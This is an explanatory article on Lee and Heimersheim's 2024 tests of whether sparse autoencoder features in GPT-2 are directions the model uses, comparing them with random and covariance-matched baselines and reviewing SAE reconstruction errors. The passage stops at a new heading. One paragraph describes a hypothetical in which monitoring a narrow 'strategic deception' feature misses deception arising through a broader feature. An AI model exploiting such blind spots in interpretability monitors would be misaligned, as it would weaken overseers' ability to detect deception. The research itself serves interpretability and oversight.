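# Daniel Lee on testing sparse autoencoders against baselines in GPT-2

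## The question and how it is measured

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small neural networks that researchers use to rewrite a language model's internal state, a long list of numbers, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Many of these directions, called features, have a meaning that a person can put into words, but that doesn't show that the language model uses them. In 2024 Daniel J. Lee tested this on GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. He shifted the model's internal state along SAE feature directions and measured how much its next-word predictions changed.

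*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that moving the model's internal state along an SAE feature direction changes its predictions more than moving it the same distance in a uniformly random direction. A uniformly random direction is a weak baseline, because the model's real internal states are not spread evenly in all directions. Compared with a direction that has more realistic statistics, some SAEs' features had a larger effect and others a smaller one, depending on how the SAE was built.

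Daniel Lee was then in the Department of Biomedical Informatics at Harvard Medical School, and his co-author Stefan Heimersheim was at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation in London. Lee published a post about the work on the online forum LessWrong in September 2024. According to the post's credit line, Lee did the experiments and the write-up with advice from Heimersheim. The paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv in October, and two workshops at the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2024 accepted it: Attributing Model Behavior at Scale and Scientific Methods for Understanding Neural Networks.

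### Activations and sparse autoencoders

GPT-2 reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, GPT-2 small holds a vector of 768 numbers. Each layer reads from this vector and adds to it, and after the last layer the model converts the result into a probability for every possible next token. The running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at one token position and one layer is called an activation.

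Interpretability researchers commonly assume that concepts correspond to directions in this 768-dimensional space, and that a model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions, which they call superposition. Superposition can work because only a few concepts are relevant to any one token, and because a space with hundreds of dimensions has room for very many directions that are nearly at right angles to one another.

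SAEs are an attempt to recover those directions. In the design that Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, used for GPT-2 small, an encoder first turns the activation x into a much longer vector f:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ReLU sets every negative number to zero, so most entries of f can be exactly zero. Each entry gives the strength of one feature. A decoder then rebuilds the activation:

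SAE(x) = W_dec f + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the SAE feature directions, each of length 1. Braun and colleagues started with 60 × 768 = 46,080 of them. The SAE's L0 is the average number of nonzero entries in f per token, and a lower L0 means a sparser description. An SAE with an L0 of 30 uses about 30 features from its dictionary to describe a typical token.

Lee compared three types of SAE, trained to minimise different quantities. A local SAE, the usual type, minimises the squared distance between x and SAE(x), plus a penalty on the entries of f that keeps most of them at zero. An end-to-end (e2e) SAE keeps the penalty but, instead of the squared distance, minimises the change in the model's predictions when SAE(x) replaces x. The e2e+ds variant (ds for "downstream") also penalises changes in the activations of later layers, to make it less likely that the SAE produces the right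 output by an unusual route through the network.

### Why a readable feature may not be one the model uses

Local training optimizes an SAE to compress activations well. Braun and colleagues point out that the SAE may therefore learn more about the structure of the dataset than about the network's computation. With a large enough dictionary, an SAE could in principle give every data point its own entry. It would then reconstruct activations very well, but its dictionary would contain no information about the parts the model uses to build its predictions.

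Heimersheim raised the same worry about SAEs in a short online note, *Are the features learned by the model the same...*. He imagines training a language model on text without Wikipedia, then training an SAE on the model's activations over text that includes it. The SAE will probably find a feature for Wikipedia's citation syntax, since that pattern is frequent in its data and helps compression. But the pattern never appeared in the model's own training text, so nothing there would have led the model to develop a dedicated direction for it.

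In his second, hypothetical example, an SAE finds a "strategic deception" feature in a model's activations while the model plays two strategy games, but the model actually computes with a broader feature for power dynamics. Anyone monitoring the narrower feature would miss deception that arises from the broader one in other settings. Heimersheim grants that this matters little to people who treat SAEs as a useful tool for describing and steering activations, but it does matter for the stronger claim that SAE features are the units in which the model computes.

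Interpretability scores alone cannot show whether an SAE's features reflect what a model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A separate language model wrote an explanation of each sampled feature, and the researchers checked how well the explanation predicted where the feature was active. In many settings the random copies scored about as well as the trained models, though the trained ones had a clearer lead at the smallest sizes. A random network has learned nothing, so its readable features must come largely from patterns in the text that are preserved as the network processes it. Features from random networks tended to fire on single tokens, while those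 from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, a difference the scores did not reflect.

There is also a theoretical reason for caution. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already contains the logical AND of every pair of its inputs. An observer could read off any of these combinations even if no later layer used it. They conclude that it is unclear how many of the features SAEs find are used in the model's computation.

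### Why a true feature should be a sensitive direction

Lee wanted evidence that did not rest on the statistics of a dataset. The idea behind his test comes from the same work on superposition. If a model packs more features into a space than the space has dimensions, their directions overlap slightly, so each active feature slightly changes the readings of all the others. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.036 (one divided by the square root of 768). With 30 features active at strength 1, and these changes random in sign, the reading for an absent feature would be around 0.2 instead of 0.

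An error of that size is tolerable in one layer, but it could grow exponentially over many layers, each computing on the noisy results of the last. Hänni and colleagues solve this in their mathematical model by placing an "error correction" layer after each layer of computation. It takes in on/off features with small interference and returns the same features with the interference reduced by a large factor. They prove that, with these layers, a network of width d can compute on a number of features that grows roughly as d to the power 1.5, over a great many steps.

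In *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) used this to predict how perturbations would affect the model's output. By their rough figures, a real activation has about 100 features on and some 20,000 off. A perturbation in a random direction spreads over all of them, so one of length 10 changes the reading of a typical feature by only about 0.36, which a noise-suppressing mechanism should remove. The output should therefore stay nearly flat for some distance around a real activation, a region they call an activation plateau. A perturbation of length 10 along one true feature direction raises that feature's reading by the full 10. Perturbations along such a direction, called a sensitive direction, should therefore cross the threshold and begin to change the output at a much shorter length than random ones.

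So if SAE features are the model's own features, they should be sensitive directions. This inference depends on a theory that started from a simplified case. Hänni and colleagues proved their results for fully connected networks with sparse on/off features, and they regarded the plateaus that Heimersheim and Mendel saw in GPT-2 as weak evidence that real models correct errors. Heimersheim warned that the plateaus might have a trivial explanation, such as GPT-2 behaving oddly on any activation unlike those it normally produces.

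The evidence has since become stronger. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested the prediction directly in six newer models and found them more sensitive along candidate feature directions than along mixtures of two such directions. Random directions showed no such difference from their mixtures. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim still allow that plateaus could reflect some general robustness acquired in training, or a mechanism that pulls stray activations back towards the region where real ones lie, without treating individual features specially. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) also report evidence of error correction, which they describe in terms of separate basins that attract nearby activations. This description fits a general pull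 towards real activations at least as well as it fits a threshold for each feature.

### The measurement

Lee's procedure changes one activation and lets the model carry on from there. The substitution is

x = x_base + αd

where x_base is the original activation, d is a direction of length 1, and α is the length of the push. He applied it to the residual stream just before layer 6, about halfway through the model, because Braun and colleagues had published their main end-to-end SAEs for that point. The layers from 6 onward then process the altered activation as usual. Fixing the length of d at 1 makes directions comparable: at any given α, every push covers the same distance, and only its direction differs.

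Lee used 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens, about 2 million tokens, from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. He perturbed the activations at every token position, increasing α from 0 to 101 for each direction. Two real activations at this layer are 81.59 apart on average, so a perturbation of 20 covers about a quarter of the typical distance, and the longest perturbations go well beyond it. Short perturbations test the theory most directly because a plateau should appear there. Long perturbations may produce activations unlike any that occur in normal use, so a large change in output is harder to interpret there.

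To express the change in output as one number, Lee used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities before the push, P, and after it, Q:

KL(P | Q) = Σ P_i ln(P_i / Q_i)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and the push changes their probabilities from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The three terms are 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.2355, 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) = −0.0811 and 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) = −0.0693. They add up to about 0.085 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. If the push had changed nothing, the result would be zero. Swapping P and Q in this example gives about 0.092 instead. Lee put the original prediction first, which gives most weight to the tokens that had high probabilities before the push.

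Lee's main result for each kind of direction is a curve of the mean KL over all 2 million tokens against α. Using the mean assumes, as Lee's post states, that directions with more functional importance change the output more on average. But the theory makes a prediction about where the plateau ends for a given activation, and averaging blurs that endpoint. If a push of length 40 leaves one token's prediction unchanged and changes another's by 1 nat, the mean is 0.5, the same as if both had drifted by half a nat with no plateau. Lee acknowledged that the shape of individual curves might hold information that the mean loses. The individual curves he inspected generally followed the averages, but less clearly.

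The post's second measure is the straight-line (L2) distance between the original and perturbed activations after layer 11, the model's last. Lee included it because it behaves more predictably than KL. For short pushes, it grows in proportion to α. It is also computed before the model's final conversion to probabilities, so it can detect changes that hardly affect the predicted tokens.

Neither number means much without a baseline. A mean KL of 0.085 for an SAE feature direction would be impressive if pushes of the same length in other directions produced 0.01, but not if they produced 0.1. Jack Lindsey at Anthropic and the researcher Wes Gurnee had run related tests on SAEs earlier in 2024. Both used uniformly random directions as the baseline and noted that the comparison might be unfair. Lee first had to find a better baseline.

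## Choosing a fair comparison direction

Heimersheim had already tried a more realistic baseline than uniformly random directions. In an experiment reported in July 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel ran GPT-2 small on ten-token inputs from OpenWebText and perturbed only the last token's activation, just before layer 1 (the second of twelve layers, since the count starts at 0). They pushed each activation towards either a real activation from an unrelated text or a random vector from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Matching the covariance makes the random vectors vary about as widely along each direction as real activations do.

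Pushes towards real activations changed the output at a shorter length than pushes towards random vectors. Heimersheim called these directions "poor man's feature directions" because they need no SAE. The difference between two real activations involves only a couple of hundred features, while a push towards a random vector is spread over nearly all of the thousands in the model. By the error-correction argument, the more concentrated push should change the output sooner, as the curves seemed to show.

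The effect also held in a larger sample. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, repeated the comparison on 1,000 prompts and recorded the length at which the output changed fastest. This length averaged about 20.6 for real targets and 26.2 for random ones, though the two distributions overlapped considerably. They measured the L2 distance after the last layer because they distrusted the shape of KL curves. The KL curve was step-like even when they perturbed the final activation, which has no later layers to correct the change.

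### The original activation inside the direction

Lee's objection concerned something the two kinds of push have in common. Each direction has the form x_target − x_base, so each one subtracts the original activation as well as adding something new. If the target lies at distance D, a push of length α gives

x_base + α(x_target − x_base)/D = (1 − α/D) x_base + (α/D) x_target

The original activation shrinks as the target grows. An SAE feature direction doesn't subtract the original activation in this way, so comparing the two directions would be unfair.

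An idealised case shows roughly how large this effect is. Suppose that all activations are at right angles to one another, have the same length, and lie 81.59 apart, the average distance at layer 6. Pushing an activation 40 towards another removes 40/81.59, or about 49%, of the original, while pushing it 40 along the difference between two unrelated activations removes none of it.

The two pushes also rotate the activation by different amounts. The push towards another activation shortens the vector to about 40.8 and turns it by 44 degrees, while the push along the unrelated difference lengthens it to about 70.2 and turns it by 35 degrees. The rotation matters because GPT-2 rescales the activation to a standard size before each block processes it, so the information that remains is mainly in its direction.

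Real activations do overlap. At layer 1, Giglemiani and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of about 0.42 between pairs, measured from the SAE's bias vector. With that much overlap, the target restores part of what the subtraction removes, so the net loss in the example falls from 49% to about 28%. An unrelated difference still removes nothing on average, because its two activations overlap equally with the original.

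Heimersheim had noticed the subtraction. He wrote in a footnote to the July post that pushing towards another activation also dampens features that are already on. He called the effect slight and left it out of his explanation.

### Five directions

Lee and Heimersheim compared five kinds of direction to isolate the effect of the subtraction. In the table, g is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, x_cov is a random vector with the mean and covariance of real activations, and x_real is an activation sampled from the 2 million tokens. They scaled every direction to length 1.

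| Direction | Formula before scaling | Subtracts the original? |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | g | No |
| Cov-random difference | x_cov − x_base | Yes |
| Cov-random mixture | x_cov,1 − x_cov,2 | No |
| Real difference | x_real − x_base | Yes |
| Real mixture | x_real,1 − x_real,2 | No |

The two "difference" directions come from the July experiment. The two mixtures are new, and the cov-random mixture became Lee's main baseline for SAEs.

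The reason for subtracting two activations, instead of using just one, comes from the linear representation hypothesis. This is the assumption that an activation is a fixed bias vector b plus a sum of feature directions d_i, each multiplied by the feature's strength f_i(x):

x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Subtracting one activation from another cancels the bias:

x_1 − x_2 ≈ Σ [f_i(x_1) − f_i(x_2)] d_i

The result is a weighted sum of features. Suppose the first activation has feature A at strength 5 and B at 2, and the second has B at 3 and C at 4. Their difference is 5A − B − 4C. The negative terms, which make up about half of a typical mixture, are a weakness of this baseline. If C is already off in the activation being tested, pushing it below zero may not correspond to anything in the model's computation, and Lee did not expect such "negative features" to be very meaningful.

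The cov-random mixture loses its mean in the same way, so apart from its scale, it is distributed like a single random draw centred on zero. Before scaling, the two mixtures therefore have the same mean and covariance, and any difference in their effects must come from other properties of real activations, such as clustering or sparse features.

### Why uniformly random directions are too weak

A uniformly random direction lies mostly along directions in which real activations hardly vary. An SAE learns to reconstruct activations, so its features tend to lie along directions in which the activations vary more, as Jack Lindsey pointed out in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024).

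A toy case with two dimensions makes the problem concrete. Activations vary along the first axis with a standard deviation of 3 and along the second with a standard deviation of 1. A push of length 1 produces a squared change in output of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and for other directions the squared response is the average of the two, weighted by how much of the push's squared length lies on each axis. A uniformly random direction has half of its squared length on each axis on average, so its mean squared response is

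0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5

A direction drawn with the covariance of the activations, then scaled to length 1, has on average 3/(3 + 1) = 75% of its squared length on the first axis. Its mean squared response is

0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 3.25

The covariance-matched direction has a 30% larger effect than the uniform one, without anyone having to identify a feature. This gain depends on the model being more sensitive where its activations vary more. If the sensitivities were reversed, the covariance-matched direction would score 1.75, below the uniform one. Finding out which case applies to GPT-2 requires measuring its sensitivities.

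### What Lee found

At layer 6, both difference directions changed the predictions more than the corresponding mixtures did. A substantial part of their effect therefore came from subtracting the original activation. Lee's post describes the effects of these pushes as stronger and "qualitatively different". Lee thought this might be related to Lindsey's observation that switching an SAE feature off has a larger effect than doubling its strength.

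The cov-random mixture had a clearly larger effect than isotropic directions, as in the toy case, so part of the apparent importance of SAE features in earlier tests could have come from a weak baseline. Real mixtures had only a slightly larger effect than cov-random mixtures. Lee and Heimersheim reran these comparisons on 15 million tokens and got the same result.

Lee also tested layer 2, much closer to where Heimersheim and Mendel had worked, and found the same ordering. Measured by L2 distance after the last layer, the gap between differences and mixtures was much smaller at layer 2 than at layer 6, so the size of the subtraction effect depends on both the layer and the output measure.

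The near-tie between the mixtures undermines the July result. Lee reproduced the original finding that real differences have a larger effect than cov-random differences. But if real differences had this advantage because real activations are made of features, real mixtures should have kept much of it, since they are made of features too. Heimersheim later added a note to the July post saying that he was less confident in the sensitive-directions result and that the baseline effects might largely explain it.

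Both of Heimersheim and Mendel's directions subtract the original activation, so subtraction alone can't explain the gap. The advantage also seems to require moving toward a real activation. Giglemiani and colleagues measured progress as a percentage of the distance to the target, and found that the output changed fastest about 52% of the way to a real activation and 65% of the way to a random one. They suggest that the model treats a mix of the two activations as the original until about 30%, and as the target from about 70%.

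Later work on a larger model fits this account. In *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) moved gradually between the activations of two prompts in GPT-2 Large. For some pairs, the output stayed close to the first prompt's output, then switched abruptly to the second's. These plateaus became flatter over successive layers and disappeared when Shinkle and Heimersheim froze the outputs of the feedforward blocks (the parts of each layer that process every token separately). The July experiment may therefore have measured mostly the distance to a neighbouring plateau, which is weak evidence of how GPT-2 responds to a feature direction added to an otherwise intact activation.

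### How good the new baseline is

The cov-random mixture is fairer than the alternatives, but it is not a feature-free control. If features vary independently, with variance v_i for feature i, a random vector with the same covariance as real activations is distributed like

mean + Σ √v_i z_i d_i

where each z_i is an independent standard normal number. This is also a sum of features. It differs from a real activation in that every feature is present at some small positive or negative strength, instead of about 100 being on and the rest off.

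A direction that fails to beat the baseline may still be meaningful. In the toy case, a push along the second axis alone scores 1, below both the uniform and the covariance-matched average, even though the model responds to it. A true feature that matters little for the next token could also score below the baseline when the baseline includes features that matter a lot.

Beating the baseline is not conclusive either. A push along the first axis alone scores 4, more than the covariance-matched 3.25, and that axis is special only in its high variance. An SAE direction that pointed along one of the directions of greatest variance in GPT-2 could beat the baseline for the same reason. Lee's post lists a better "positive" baseline, one that represents a true feature direction, as future work. Without one, a curve above the cov-random mixture shows that a direction has more effect than a typical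 covariance-matched one, but not whether it has as much effect as a real feature should. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later avoided part of this problem by comparing candidate features with mixtures of those same candidates.

The baseline may also be unrealistic in ways that covariance does not capture. Lee expected this, since real activations probably form clusters, which a normal distribution lacks. Finlayson and colleagues later compared real activations with random ones of matched mean and covariance in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and confirmed that the models process them differently. Real activations generally grew moderately in length as they passed through the layers, while random ones shrank at many layers.

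A simple threshold on this growth separated the two groups well. AUROC, the usual score for such a test, is the probability that a randomly chosen real activation ranks above a randomly chosen synthetic one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the best layer, the score was 0.965 for Qwen 3 8B, 0.983 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.997 for OLMo 3 7B. Other layers did much worse, with Llama scoring 0.555 at layer 31 and Qwen slightly below chance at layer 36.

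Finlayson and colleagues also followed paths from one activation to another. Between two real activations they usually found a barrier, a zone where small movements along the path produced large changes a few layers later. They generally found none between pairs of covariance-matched random vectors. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from random ones with scores of 0.938 to 0.984. This supports the idea that moving towards a real activation is a special case, and is another reason to keep x_base out of the baseline direction.

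These tests concern where an activation lies, but Lee's baseline is a direction. He added the scaled difference of two covariance-matched random vectors to a real activation, and never gave GPT-2 such a vector as an activation in its own right. Random vectors can be easy to distinguish from real activations even when the differences between them are a reasonable baseline for perturbations. The nearly equal results for real and cov-random mixtures suggest that this is roughly the case at layer 6.

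There is one contrary result for directions in GPT-2. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) computed how fast the model's loss changes for an infinitesimally small push. From layer 3 onwards, the loss changed significantly faster along differences between arbitrary real activations than along either isotropic or covariance-adjusted random directions. By this measure, covariance matching leaves out something that affects the output.

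The conflict with Lee's near-tie may be smaller than it looks. The loss depends only on the probability of the actual next token, while KL depends on the whole distribution. The gradient also describes only the starting point, and a plateau can end far from there. If real mixtures have an advantage only for very short pushes, it would hardly show in Lee's mean curves, because KL is close to zero for every direction at those lengths.

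## Are SAE reconstruction errors unusually harmful?

An SAE never reproduces an activation exactly. In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, published in March 2024, Wes Gurnee found that replacing a GPT-2 activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. Gurnee drew his random directions uniformly, so Lee repeated the comparison with the mixture baselines.

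### Gurnee's test

Gurnee used SAEs that Joseph Bloom had trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, each with 32 × 768 = 24,576 features, and ran them on 2 million tokens. For each activation x he computed the length of the reconstruction error,

ε = ‖SAE(x) − x‖

and picked a random point at the same distance ε from x. He then ran the model once with SAE(x) in place of x and once with the random point. Depending on the layer, the mean KL was 2.2 to 4.5 times as high with SAE(x). The loss rose by two to four times as much. A few extreme tokens could not account for the gap, because the whole distribution of KL values had shifted upwards.

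The harm came from the direction of the reconstruction, not from shrinkage, a known fault in which an SAE's reconstructions are too short. When Gurnee kept the direction of x but gave it the length of SAE(x), KL was almost zero. Rescaling SAE(x) to the length of x slightly increased KL.

Errors at neighbouring tokens might also be correlated and add up, while random errors would not. To test this, Gurnee replaced the activation at a single position, token 32, in 16,000 texts. KL fell for every kind of substitution, but it was still more than twice as high for the SAE reconstruction as for the random point at both token 32 and token 33, except at token 33 in layer 11.

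The gap was smaller for SAEs trained on the output of GPT-2's attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. Their KL was 0.9 to 1.7 times the random point's. Gurnee had expected this because replacing the whole residual stream is a much bigger intervention than replacing one layer's output.

He called the errors pathological because they were systematic. SAE reconstructions tended to be unusually harmful compared with other points at the same distance from the original activation x. Standard SAE training minimises this distance, so an SAE's reconstructions could get closer to the activations without better preserving the model's behaviour.

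The harm also varied between tokens. For a sample of single tokens at layer 6, Gurnee compared the SAE's reconstruction with 500 random points. Many reconstructions did about as much harm as a typical random point, but many others did far more.

Gurnee's first possible explanation was that his baseline was unfair, though he listed others, including too little training and features that are not linear. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions and 500 of them have no effect on the model's output. A uniformly random push has about half of its squared length in those 500 dimensions. For short pushes, KL grows roughly with the square of the length, so an error of the same length confined to the other 500 dimensions would raise KL about twice as much. By the same arithmetic, a ratio of 4.5 would require about 78% of the random push's squared length to be in dimensions that have no effect.

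One commenter on the post, who had worked on the theory of computation in superposition, thought the gap might even be evidence for SAEs. If an SAE has found the model's true features but gets their strengths slightly wrong, its error falls on a few features, and error correction may not remove it the way it removes a random error. Gurnee replied that if this were so, the SAE's KL should always be far above that of the random points, but his comparison of single tokens did not show this.

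### The rerun with realistic directions

Lee replaced each activation in turn with the SAE's reconstruction, SAE(x), and with points at the same distance along an isotropic random direction, a cov-random mixture and a real mixture. Lee replicated Gurnee's finding that isotropic points produce much lower KL than SAE(x). The two mixtures generally produced KL much closer to that of SAE(x).

With Bloom's SAEs, the reconstruction error was more harmful than the cov-random mixture at some layers and less harmful at others. At layer 6, where Lee also tried SAEs with different L0 values, the reconstructions and both mixtures had nearly the same KL. He could not explain the variation between layers, but he lists the baseline, the SAEs and peculiarities of individual layers as possible causes. In a later study of SAE errors, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark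 (2024) summarise Lee's finding as showing that the effect disappears with the new baseline. That is about right for layer 6 but too strong for the model as a whole.

SAE errors are just as harmful when compared with a better baseline. Suppose the mean KL is 0.3 for an SAE's reconstructions, 0.1 for isotropic points and 0.3 for mixtures. The SAE's errors are then no worse than the mixtures, but they still change the predictions by 0.3 nats. An SAE that captured what the model uses should do better than the mixtures, because its errors would mostly affect things that matter little to the output. At layer 6, the usual kind of SAE did no better than a realistic random direction.

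Lee's averages also do not show whether the harm from mixtures is as uneven as Gurnee had found it to be for reconstructions.

### Longer and shorter errors

Replacing x with SAE(x) tests the error at only one length, so Lee also scaled SAE(x) − x to length 1 and pushed activations by increasing amounts in that direction. KL generally stayed nearly flat at first, then rose more or less linearly. For local SAEs, the curves stayed close to those for the cov-random mixture, and SAEs with a lower L0 had more harmful error directions.

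With end-to-end SAEs, by contrast, KL stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply, for both the e2e and the e2e+ds variants. Lee expected KL to be low at first because the SAE's own output lies on this curve, at length ε, and end-to-end training lowers KL at that point. These SAEs' reconstructions were further from the original activations than those of local SAEs, but changed the model's predictions much less. Training doesn't constrain points beyond the SAE's output, which may be why KL later rises so steeply.

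Lee and Heimersheim write that L0 has opposite effects on these curves at short and long lengths, but the details they give describe the same effect at both. They say that lower L0 results in greater KL below a length of 50, apart from the e2e SAEs with L0 values of 21.0 and 27.5, and that lower L0 also has the stronger effect above 70. The mistake is probably in the sentence about short lengths, where "lower" should be "higher". In his post, Lee discusses the reversal as a real pattern and suspects that training on KL causes it, because it disappears for e2e SAEs when he measures L2 distance after the last layer.

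### Does the error contain part of the original activation?

Lee and Heimersheim considered mixtures a fair comparison for SAE errors because the errors "do not necessarily involve the original activation". But the error, SAE(x) − x, subtracts any part of x that the SAE leaves out, and Lee had already found that subtracting the original activation makes a push more harmful.

Engels and colleagues provide evidence that SAE errors do depend on x. They studied 329 SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, using about 247,000 activations to fit and test a linear map from activations to SAE errors. On held-out activations, the map explained about half of the variance in the error vector, ranging from 15% to 72% across SAEs. The predicted part of x − SAE(x) had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with x, so moving from x towards SAE(x) partly removes x.

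Roughly, if the predictable part makes up half of the error's squared length, its length is about 0.71 of the whole, and 0.5 × 0.71 ≈ 0.35 of the error points directly against x. A push towards an unrelated activation of equal length, at right angles to x, has a component of 0.71 against x. An SAE error would therefore contain about half as much subtraction of x as Lee's difference directions, while his mixtures contain none on average.

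Selectively omitting active features could matter more than simply shortening the activation, which Gurnee found hardly changed GPT-2's predictions. When an SAE misses an active feature, its reconstruction switches that feature off, whereas a mixture does so only by chance. A baseline that removed as much active content as the SAE error does would probably have a higher KL than the mixtures, and SAE errors might then look milder than average. This is an inference from newer models and types of SAE, so the size of the effect may differ in GPT-2.

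### What the errors consist of

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, attributes SAE error both to structure in the activations that a sparse dictionary fits poorly and to mistakes in fitting the dictionary. Engels and colleagues tried to separate the error's components by training one new SAE on the linearly predictable part and another on the remainder. The SAE for the remainder left 59% of the variance unexplained, versus 54% for the predictable part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. They concluded that the predictable part probably contains more features that the original SAE had not yet learned.

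When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's loss fell roughly in proportion to that part's size. At the middle layers they studied, the unpredictable part stayed about the same size as SAEs grew wider at a fixed L0, so widening them alone may not remove it.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports the idea that some of the predictable error consists of missing features. SAEs trained only on clinical text reconstructed Gemma 2 9B's activations with smaller errors than general-purpose SAEs did, and a linear map predicted less of the remaining error. The clinical SAEs apparently captured features that the general ones missed because they had a narrower range of text to cover.

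In *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, tested whether a model needs the information in these errors. They examined how Gemma 2 2B matches a verb to its subject in phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". They replaced the residual-stream errors at the last token with their averages over the dataset, at all but the last two layers. Performance fell to 0.13, on a scale where 1 is the full model and 0 is the model with every component averaged out. Restoring about 25 features at layers 18 and 19 to their normal values brought it back to around 0.8.

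The errors from earlier layers thus seem to help the model compute those later features. They also appear to carry specific information about the subject, because inserting the errors from a sentence with a different subject moved the model towards the verb form for that sentence. This is evidence against the possibility that removing the errors does harm only by producing unnatural activations.

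Some of the harm is surprisingly easy to fix. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained SAEs in the usual way, then trained them on both KL divergence and reconstruction error for the last 25 million tokens. This reduced the extra loss from inserting the SAE by 20–50% in Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. A much smaller correction, a rank-2 change to the SAE's weights, achieved more than half of that improvement. Combining different kinds of correction added little, so Karvonen suspected a common source of error. Such a simple correction could not remove the effect of mixture directions, which vary at random from token to token. SAE errors can therefore be systematic, as Gurnee thought, even if they do as much harm on average as the mixtures.

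In GPT-2, the usual accuracy scores understate the error. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a few extremely large values cause about 97% of the variance in its middle-layer activations to lie along a single direction. Their SAEs missed about 14% of the variance outside that direction, but because this was only 0.4% of the total, they still explained 99.6% of the variance overall. When they trained SAEs with the dominant direction removed and added it back afterwards, the damage to model performance fell by up to 44% in the affected models.

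This direction could also distort Lee's cov-random baseline. If he included the extreme values when he estimated the covariance, most cov-random mixtures would point nearly along that axis. Real mixtures would be less affected if the extreme values occur at only a few tokens. SAE errors at layer 6 were also about as harmful as real mixtures, so the main result does not depend on the covariance estimate.

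Reconstructions also keep the plateaus around real activations, at least early in the model. Within a plateau, small changes to an activation barely affect the model's output. At layer 1 of GPT-2, Giglemiani and colleagues built synthetic activations by taking the SAE features active on a real token and swapping each for another that fires about equally often. They pushed these activations towards random ones and recorded when the L2 distance after the last layer passed 20. The synthetic activations reached that threshold sooner than real ones, so their plateaus were weaker. Choosing features with realistic angles to the strongest feature helped, but the plateaus were still only about as strong as those around random vectors.

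Reconstruction error explained little of this difference. SAE reconstructions of real activations also had plateaus. The output changed fastest at an average length of 20.7 for pushes towards these reconstructions, compared with 20.6 for pushes towards the real activations. The synthetic activations used the same dictionary as the reconstructions, so they lacked the right combination of features.

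## Do SAE features move the output more than the baseline?

An SAE that reconstructs activations poorly could still contain directions that the model uses. Jack Lindsey tested individual features in an experiment in Anthropic's April 2024 update. He trained an SAE on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. For each feature, he took inputs on which it was active, set its strength to zero or doubled it, and measured the average increase in the model's loss.

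Switching a feature off and doubling it move the activation the same distance in opposite directions. For a feature active at strength 5, that distance is 5. Lindsey compared these changes with several controls, including one he considered stronger than uniformly random directions. He concluded that SAE features are high-leverage ways to influence the output, though he called the results preliminary.

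Only one layer remained after Lindsey's intervention, so the model had little opportunity to suppress noise over successive layers. Switching a feature off also removes information that the model may be using for the current token. The error-correction theory's prediction is clearest for the reverse case, where a previously absent feature appears.

### Lee's test with inactive features

For each token, Lee picked a random feature that was alive (active on some text) but inactive in the sequence containing the token. He then pushed the activation along that feature's decoder direction. Choosing at random gives rare features as much weight as common ones. One of the end-to-end SAEs he used had about 22,000 live features and an L0 of 27.5, meaning that an average of 27.5 features were active per token, so its average feature was active on only about one token in 800.

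The pushes were probably long compared with the features' usual strengths. If each activation is a fixed bias plus 30 equally strong features at right angles, and two activations share no features, the distance between them is √60 times the strength of one feature. The average distance at layer 6 was 81.59, which gives a strength of about 10.5. Lee's most detailed comparison used lengths of 20, 40 and 61, roughly two to six times that strength. Real features vary widely in strength, so this is only a guide to the scale.

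Features from all three types of SAE changed the predictions more than isotropic directions did. Lee and Heimersheim found that some SAEs' features had a larger effect than the cov-random mixture and others had a smaller one, depending on the type of SAE and its L0. Within each type, a lower L0 went with a larger effect. According to Daniel Lee's post, features that were already active generally showed the same pattern.

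Lee suggested that the L0 result might arise because features from sparser SAEs are better aligned with the top principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. When an SAE uses only a few features per token, each one has to account for more of the activation, which favours such directions. These directions can beat the cov-random mixture without being the model's own features. Comparing each SAE feature with random directions of equal variance would help to separate this explanation from one based on the model's own features, but Lee did not report such a test.

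Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, cited by Braun and colleagues, found that a model's output was more sensitive to changes along SAE features than along principal components. This earlier result makes it less likely that variance explains everything. But the experiment did not compare SAEs with different L0 values in GPT-2, so it does not answer Lee's question about sparsity.

### The case for end-to-end training

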